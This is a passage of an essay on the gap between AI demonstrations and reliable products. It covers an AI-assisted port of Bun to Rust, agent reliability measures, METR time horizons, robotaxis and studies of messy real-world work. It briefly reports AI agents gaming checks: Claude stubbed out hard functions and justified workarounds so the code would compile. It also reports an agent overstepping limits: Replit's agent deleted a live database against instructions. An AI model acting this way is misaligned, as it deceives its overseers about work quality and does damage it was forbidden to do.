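This would explain why laboratories had nothing to show, but it also makes the schlep explanation harder to test, because a prototype that fails over small details looks much like one that fails because the model lacks a skill. The cause is easier to identify afterwards. If engineers eventually succeed with the same model, the details were the problem, but if they succeed only with a new model, the old one probably lacked a skill.

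### Large projects in 2026

By 2026 models were completing the kind of project Newman had asked about. Epoch AI, the institute where Ege Erdil worked, developed a test with METR called MirrorCode, in which an AI system has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. The system's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools.

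The bioinformatics toolkit gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The original programs' code is public, so the models may have seen it in training. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorised code and found that models recreated several programs without such signs and failed on programs with them, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all the successes.

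Older tests of software engineering often capped spending at $1 to $10 per task, so they could not have revealed a success that cost $251. Some demonstrations may have been missing because nobody paid for a long enough run. But the models had also improved. In the newsletter *Import AI 466*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the test developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Those models could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

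The researcher at Redwood Research tried the system on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After the researcher spent an hour or two writing guidance, the system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work in each. In one project, the result was close to or better than a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor, and the system tended to stop too early, so the researcher had to restate its priorities and tell it to continue.

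### The port of Bun

The most detailed account of a project on this scale comes from Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks when they got this wrong. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program ever runs. (A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run.)

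In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to port Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how the patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, which was not explicit in the Zig code, and recorded the answers in a second document. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them himself. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

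Sumner organised the work in about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent did a task, at least two others looked for mistakes and another fixed them. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

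The first large run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the project used commands that hid or erased each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Both fixes are clear examples of tinkering because he changed the instructions without changing the model.

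According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start and deal with the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Getting every test to pass on all six platforms took several more days. Along the way, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and a forgotten setting made its disk so slow that a single search could freeze everything for minutes.

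At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original program. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He says his team would never have spent a year on this and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs one at a time.

Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. In support of this claim, the programmer Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that was not yet publicly available. By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the port had introduced.

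### Why a port is a favourable case

Sumner did not have to decide what the new program should do, because the old one already did it. An agent could check how a function should behave by reading the Zig version. The work was also easy to divide, since each Zig file became one Rust file.

The tests helped even more. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. The tests made more than a million checks on each main operating system. The compiler provided another kind of check, and the 16,000 errors it reported served as a list of jobs to hand out.

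Redwood Research explains that this kind of checking makes such a difference because a system that can easily test its own work can keep trying, and a bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test exposes it. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models on similar tasks. When the Redwood researcher gave the system an AI research problem that depended more on good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' worth on the software projects. Results on that problem were also easy to check, so tests alone do not make a task easy.

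Even a million checks missed some faults. One line of Bun's code both checked a result and added a file to a list. In Zig, the line always ran. The Rust version looked the same and ran during development, but the compiler removed it from the finished program. As a result, the file never reached the list, and a feature for web developers sometimes broke.

The port also had an unusually good supervisor. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, had early access to a model, and spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. A company replacing its billing software may have nobody who understands the whole old system and few tests to check the new one. It may also want the new system to behave differently, in which case someone has to decide how.

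The port is still the sort of demonstration Newman asked for, and Anthropic put the result into a product. It does not meet a harder test he suggested in the same exchange, which was that an AI independently complete 80% of real tasks of a given length. The port was one supervised success, so it cannot show what share of projects would succeed.

The evidence also suggests that Newman was right about the models of 2023. The large demonstrations used newer models, and MirrorCode scores rose sharply within a year as models improved. Sumner doesn't report trying an older model in the same workflows, so we can't tell from his account how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the harness. But nothing here suggests that more schlep would have enabled GPT-4 to complete the port. Kokotajlo had not claimed that it would, and his forecast of rapid progress has held up well for software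 that is easy to test.

### Where the remaining work lies

AI developers now supply much of the harness themselves. The workflows Sumner used are a feature of Claude Code, and he says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness. When Anthropic bought Bun, it also acquired software that Claude Code runs on. A customer who starts a similar project today can begin with tools that specialists would have had to build themselves a few years ago.

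Sumner provided the guide to Bun's patterns, the tests and the judgement about when the agents were going wrong, none of which Claude Code could have supplied. He could do this quickly because he knew the code and his team had spent years writing tests for it. That earlier work is part of the reason the port took 11 days. A customer who hadn't done similar work would have to do it first, or pay someone to learn the business well enough to do it.

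## Reliability and the example of self-driving cars

Sumner could tolerate some mistakes in the port of Bun because tests caught most of them and his team could fix the rest after release. An AI travel agent needs to be more reliable. One that books the right destination for 90% of its customers makes an impressive demonstration, but it sends the other 10% to the wrong place.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use this example in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish *capability* from *reliability*. A system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task, but it isn't reliable. Some uses of machine learning don't need much reliability. A weather forecast is useful if it is more accurate than the old method, even if it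 is often wrong. But people expect a consumer product to behave like ordinary software, which does the same thing every time.

Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on how easily someone can find the errors. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, and an AI system does it correctly nine times in ten. The person checks every result and redoes the bad ones. If the check takes 10 minutes, the person spends an average of 16 minutes per job (10 for the check, plus a tenth of 60). If the check takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes, and the system is hardly worth having. If nobody checks, whether 90% is good enough depends on how much damage the errors do.

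In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan thought the consequences of errors explained much of where AI agents were and weren't working. He found tools that research a question more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a report doesn't commit the user to anything, while a purchase costs money.

### From 90% to 99.9%

To get from 90% to 99.9% reliability, engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 errors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the techniques used to reach 90% can do this, and there are at least two reasons to agree.

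Rare faults are hard to find. If a fault affects one task in ten, an engineer has a 95% chance of seeing it within 29 trials. If it affects one task in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 trials for the same chance, and fixing it raises the success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The other is that voting cannot remove errors that recur on every attempt. If a system is right 90% of the time and a tenth of its errors are of this kind, no number of votes will raise its accuracy above 99%.

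Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the process of improving reliability a "march of nines". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said that each further nine (90%, 99%, 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built a reliable shopping agent that was slow and expensive because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said this would be very convincing, since he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. The million-step puzzle is close to the experiment Cotra described, except that every step has a known right answer and nothing unexpected happens.

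### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from task completion for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

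Their measure of consistent results shows why accuracy is not enough. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and the measure is the average score over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but a company could give the second agent only the jobs it can do.

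Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually coped when a tool failed, yet many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. A company needs a model that can identify its likely errors if it wants to pass doubtful cases to a person. Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

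Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each test, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Their overall score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which many customers won't care about. The results are good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, but they don't show how reliable a carefully engineered product could be.

### Ord's half-life and the 80% time horizon

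METR's *time horizons* are another way to see how requiring more reliability limits the length of tasks a model can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple relationship between an agent's success rate and the length of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The model assumes that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, and that one failure ruins the task. The success rate then follows the formula for errors over many steps, with each minute as a step. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive element, which equals its 50% horizon. If *T* is the half-life, the agent succeeds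 on a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*), so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The horizon for any other success rate *q* is *T* × ln(*q*)/ln(0.5). For 80% this gives 0.322*T*, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's early results were roughly consistent with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4.

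Ord also calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%, and each further nine would take about two more years. If horizons doubled every four months, each further nine would take a little over a year.

Later results fit a constant failure rate less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. The table compares a constant failure rate with a METR-style curve that passes through both figures.

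| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, curve through both METR figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The figures for 99% are extrapolations and are too uncertain to plan a product around. They differ by a factor of nearly 40, so a model's 50% horizon is very weak evidence of what it can do at the reliability many products need.

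### Why the two horizons are so far apart

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. For example, an agent may fail early because it misunderstands the instructions, but usually finish if it gets past that point. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and found that the rate fell as tasks got longer. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate. But in Hamilton's curves for leading models, the rate falls only enough to produce ratios between about 3.5 and 6.6.

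Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon over the whole set is 21 minutes and its 50% horizon is 111 minutes, a ratio of 5.3. The overall failure rate seems to fall with length because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

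Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single curve of success against task length can't separate these explanations. If a curve like METR's gives a ratio above 4, failure rates within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Running the same model on the same task several times helps separate them, because a model that fails through random slips should succeed on some attempts, while a model that can't do the task should fail every time.

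METR's data look more like the second case. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. METR's tasks include many that are trivial or hopeless for a given model, so this result is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found on other tests.

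Zhao also reports another researcher's related finding that requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter on METR's original tasks and 2.4 times shorter on the newer set. It would have become four times shorter if task length fixed difficulty and the failure rate were constant. Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence that the failure rate falls within a task for any model. For the five leading models in the original data, including Opus 4.5, it suggested that the rate rises. The analysis depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data and, for the newer tasks, also on how METR obtained the human times.

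The measurements may also exaggerate the gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, so a small change in the success rate can change the horizon substantially.

Uneven difficulty therefore seems the best explanation for much of the gap, although the evidence isn't conclusive. If so, Opus 4.5 could do some five-hour tasks reliably but fail some half-hour tasks every time. A company would gain more from finding out which tasks the model does reliably than from giving it only short ones. Retrying the tasks it fails wouldn't help, so engineers would need to change the harness or wait for a better model.

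### Christiano's bets on robotaxis

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a long wait between a good demonstration and a reliable product. Early in 2016, Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. That April he put the chance at 60%, but by 2018 he had lowered it below 50%.

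He lost the bets. In July 2023 he thought that only Phoenix, where a service had opened in 2022, might meet the standard. Some readers argued that other cities should count, since Cruise, owned by General Motors, was operating in several. But Cruise had waiting lists, and one San Francisco user could get a car only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. in half the city. General Motors gave up on Cruise's service in December 2024.

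Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject before he bet. In hindsight, he thought the evidence available in 2016 supported a forecast of 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He stressed that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic tests. He thought this applied throughout machine learning, but he still gave transformative AI at least a 30% chance of arriving within ten years.

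He also made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years, or around the start of 2026, for robotaxis to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities. In a 2026 comment, he reported that the website of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest. He believed that a few still had waiting lists and expected robotaxis to meet his test a little before the three-year mark. That would be about three years later than he had bet in 2016, but only a few months later than he forecast in 2023. He added that self-driving cars had still come sooner than most technical people expected in 2016.

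### Waymo's growth

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the first period and doubled in the second, each about 11 months long. Launches in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026 brought Waymo to ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

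Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and planned to prepare for service in over 20 more cities, including London and Tokyo. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo set a goal of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It has since announced nearly 250 square miles of additional territory across five cities, including Nashville.

These are the company's own figures. They show that many people can now buy the service, but ride counts alone don't measure how often the cars make mistakes.

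### What held robotaxis back

Karpathy had an almost perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. The first service that Christiano thought might count came eight years later, and it took about four more years for there to be ten. Several causes of delay overlapped during that time, and the available accounts don't show how many years each one added.

Much of the early work was on perception and rare events, which overlap because unusual objects and conditions are the hardest to recognise. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that something a driver might meet once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every week or month. Drago Anguelov, who led the company's research, said in 2021 that using machine learning to handle situations with almost no examples was still an open research problem. In October 2025, Waymo still described snow as a challenge.

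Regulation has mattered more as the service has spread. In 2023, California's regulator postponed a vote on whether Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis. Christiano thought in 2023 that the technology and regulation were both mature enough for deployment, and that better technology would have made deployment significantly faster.

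Cost probably explains part of the slow expansion. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 82,000 vehicles from two carmakers, but Nair (2026), in *Waymo to provide 5,00,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, puts its fleet at 3,067 in December 2025. Karpathy thought the fleet was small because the cars were not yet economical, although he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. The pandemic also hurt the whole ride-hailing business, and Christiano called it a major setback.

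Waymo put its cars into service before they could handle everything. It limits them to areas it has mapped in detail, and a car that can't determine which lane to take can stop and request help from a staff member, who may draw a path for it. This is tinkering on a very large scale, and it works because the car can usually detect when it needs help. Waymo also improved its models over the same years, so its success doesn't show that engineering alone would have been enough.

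### How far other work resembles driving

Christiano thinks some people rely too much on one example when they conclude from this history that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Most minutes of driving are easy, but it is important to avoid a mistake in the rare dangerous moment. Software engineers can think, write tests and check their work before anyone uses it, rather than having to make a long series of instant decisions.

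The time needed for checking makes this difference larger. A person who supervises a self-driving car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so the car saves her no time until she can stop watching. A programmer may review in ten minutes what would have taken an hour to write, so a coding tool can be useful even while it makes many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues say this human review is why coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability.

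Engineers also had less freedom to improve the models in cars. Tesla's self-driving computer had a power limit of about 100 watts, partly to protect the car's range, and this limit made it hard to use a much larger model. Language models usually run in data centres and don't face this limit.

Karpathy agrees that many jobs don't need the reliability of driving, but he thinks serious software does. A single mistake in such software can expose the personal details of millions of people. Tests reduce this danger but don't remove it. In Bun, for example, some faults survived a million checks. An agent with direct access to a company's systems can also do harm before anyone reviews its work. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after being told not to.

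Both arguments can be right about software, because they concern different ways of using it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The tool that searches supplier contracts could be released with a 90% success rate if a lawyer reads each clause it finds and can tolerate a few omissions. If the same tool cancelled contracts by itself, its developers would face a problem much closer to Waymo's.

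## Work that is hard to specify and hard to check

A supplier contract either lets the supplier raise prices without notice or it doesn't, so a lawyer can tell whether an AI tool has read the clause correctly. Much office work has no right answer to check against. Suppose the lawyer's manager asks her to "sort out" the supplier contracts before a budget meeting. She has to decide which contracts matter, how much risk the company will accept and which suppliers it should avoid annoying. Nobody has written down the answers, and the manager may not know what he wants until he sees the result.

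### How a test task differs from a job

Most tests of AI systems are scored by a program, so their developers state the goal clearly, supply the necessary files and choose a result that software can check. METR based its time horizons on 170 tasks of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) acknowledges that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. An employer who wants a good small language model might set a target for accuracy, but a model that met the target and took a minute to produce each token would be useless, even if the instructions didn't mention speed.

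Jobs also depend on context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, someone who has maintained a program for years may guess the cause of a new bug from similar earlier ones. She also knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from its own code. Skilled contractors who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the AI models of 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew them but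 struggled to work within a large existing codebase.

METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people who are usually new to it. A job that takes an employee five minutes could therefore count as more than an hour's work on METR's scale, and a model with a one-hour time horizon might fail at jobs that employees find trivial.

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still did so many ten-minute tasks themselves if AI systems could do hour-long ones. The essay's main example is email. Models can write a polite reply faster than any person, but they often lack the information to decide what the reply should say, such as whether the recipient is interested in a possible job and when she is free, or what she discussed with someone who is following up about a project.

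Some of this is easy to fix. For example, an engineer can give the model access to a calendar. But giving it access to conversations would mean recording them, which raises security and privacy problems and requires everyone involved to consent.

### From passing the tests to acceptance

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examines several software tasks that were scored automatically and then reviewed by humans. One task, from the large open-source JavaScript library stdlib-js, was to write a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. This is harder than it sounds because a computer may store one visible character, such as a family emoji, as several symbols. The instructions specified the function's inputs and linked to related code in the library.

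The maintainers had written 26 tests for their own version, covering empty texts, positions counted from the end, Hindi and Chinese characters, and emoji with different skin tones. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see the tests, wrote a function that passed them all. METR's reviewers agreed that it did the same thing as the maintainers' version.

The reviewers still judged that the project could not accept the code as it stood. The agent hadn't written adequate tests of its own, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and the code broke the formatting rules. The code was also longer than necessary, partly because the agent hadn't used the library's existing function for counting characters. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

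None of this suggests that the task was beyond the model. The library's files contained the existing function and many examples of acceptable documentation. But the agent had to notice that they mattered, and the automatic score would have been the same either way.

METR gave the agent 18 tasks from stdlib-js and another large project that had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could accept without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the average time the maintainers had spent on a task.

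The study was small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR used a simple harness. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so a small company might have accepted the function.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better methods. It asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

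The maintainers accepted 68% of those human changes. Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score under human review was 24 percentage points lower than their automatic score.

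This is much better than none out of 15, but METR warns against comparing the two results. The human solutions in the later study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four of the earlier attempts that passed. The later study is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on larger changes that have to meet every requirement.

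METR does not claim that the rejected changes reveal a limit in the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually receives comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompts and a better harness could probably solve many of the remaining problems, though it didn't test this.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Human review shows whether a model's work is acceptable, but a company also wants to know whether the model saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a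 code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, which the researchers corrected because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found some evidence for five of the 21 they considered:

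- developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help;
- they already knew the projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code;
- the AI tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions;
- the tools didn't use important knowledge that the developers had but nobody had written down.

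The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because the trial was designed to measure the overall effect. But several causes fit what METR found in its own code. An expert can do the job quickly herself, so AI can save her little time.

A rough calculation illustrates this. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a model's attempt at one of the issues in METR's code. Suppose a maintainer reviews every attempt and redoes the bad ones from scratch. If the job would take her five minutes, the model must succeed more than 70% of the time before it saves her anything. If the job would take her 20 minutes, the model only has to succeed more than 17.5% of the time. (Easy jobs are usually quicker to review than this average, but the calculation also leaves out the time she spends writing instructions.)

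METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for those ten, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

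METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

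METR believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, the slowdown of early 2025 was not a lasting feature of work that depends on context. But the models, the tools and the developers' skill with them all changed between the two trials, so the comparison can't show whether better models or better engineering caused any improvement.

### Does messy work improve more slowly?

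METR uses the word *messiness* for features of real work that tests usually lack. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of these features and had two contractors and a researcher label which ones each of the longer tasks in METR's collection has. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. The table lists six of the 16.

| Feature | What the task involves |
|---|---|
| Unstated scoring | The agent has to guess how to balance goals whose importance is unclear |
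| Information seeking | The agent needs facts that it couldn't know in advance |
| No means of checking | The task provides no way to check an answer before handing it in |
| Changing environment | Conditions change even if the agent does nothing |
| Irreversible mistakes | Someone new to the task could easily make an early error that permanently lowers the score |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others or manage several processes at once |

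The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a roughly 8% lower success rate. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not, so other differences between tasks also mattered a lot.

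However, models improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into these two groups. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

A constant disadvantage on messy work affects a forecast very differently from a slower rate of progress. Suppose that messiness makes a model's time horizon *k* times shorter, and that horizons double every *D* days for all kinds of work. Messy work then lags behind tidy work by *D* × log₂(*k*) days. With the 218-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues use in an example, the lag is 0.6 years if the horizon is half as long, two years if it is ten times shorter, and four years if it is a hundred times shorter.

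A slower rate would cause a longer delay. The same example starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, models would reach tasks that take a person a month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If horizons on messy work took twice as long to double, reaching month-long messy tasks would take another 4.8 years, and the gap between messy and tidy work would keep growing.

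Equal rates would therefore mean that messiness delays products without permanently blocking them. METR's result supports this for the tasks it tested, but those tasks were much tidier than most jobs. Even the messier ones had goals clear enough for a program to score. METR measured the share of tasks completed, and equal gains in that share don't prove that time horizons grew at the same rate in both groups.

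Scores under the maintainers' review rose 9.6 percentage points a year less than automatic scores, which would suggest that the gap is growing. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, scores under human review rose faster. Neither study shows a clear slowdown on messy work, but the work they tested was less messy than a typical job.

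Kwa and colleagues also found that people and models don't always have trouble with the same kind of mess. In one task, the worker had to find a fact in a set of documents. When METR gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report to look in, the time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, the instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

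### Whole projects for clients

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects instead of short tasks. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours.

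Each agent received the client's brief and the files the freelancer had worked from. Trained reviewers then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work ordered. The reviewers agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

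In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, though developers have since replaced the agents tested. Direct comparisons showed that newer agents were already producing better work, although almost none of it was good enough for a client.

Missing context is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the brief and files contained enough information to do the work, and they excluded projects that required talking to the client. The agents had to handle many file types, work with images, sound and 3D models, and meet a professional standard throughout. Some of that standard is hard to describe, but most of the difficulty seems to come from doing the work itself.

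The scoring also gives no credit for partial success. An agent that did nine tenths of a project well would score the same as one that produced nothing, though a freelancer might find the first agent's draft a useful starting point.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gave a much more favourable result at about the same time. It consists of separate office tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as close to human level on these tasks. They think this shows that AI could help people a great deal with parts of their jobs, but not that it could complete whole projects.

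The kind of work can matter more than its length. Epoch AI's essay cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks done with a mouse and keyboard. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best AI systems in spring 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time, even though models of that period could do about half of METR's hour-long software tasks. Epoch AI expected the best systems to exceed 85% by the end of that year, which would mean that this kind of weakness can disappear quickly.

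The table compares results for models released in 2025.

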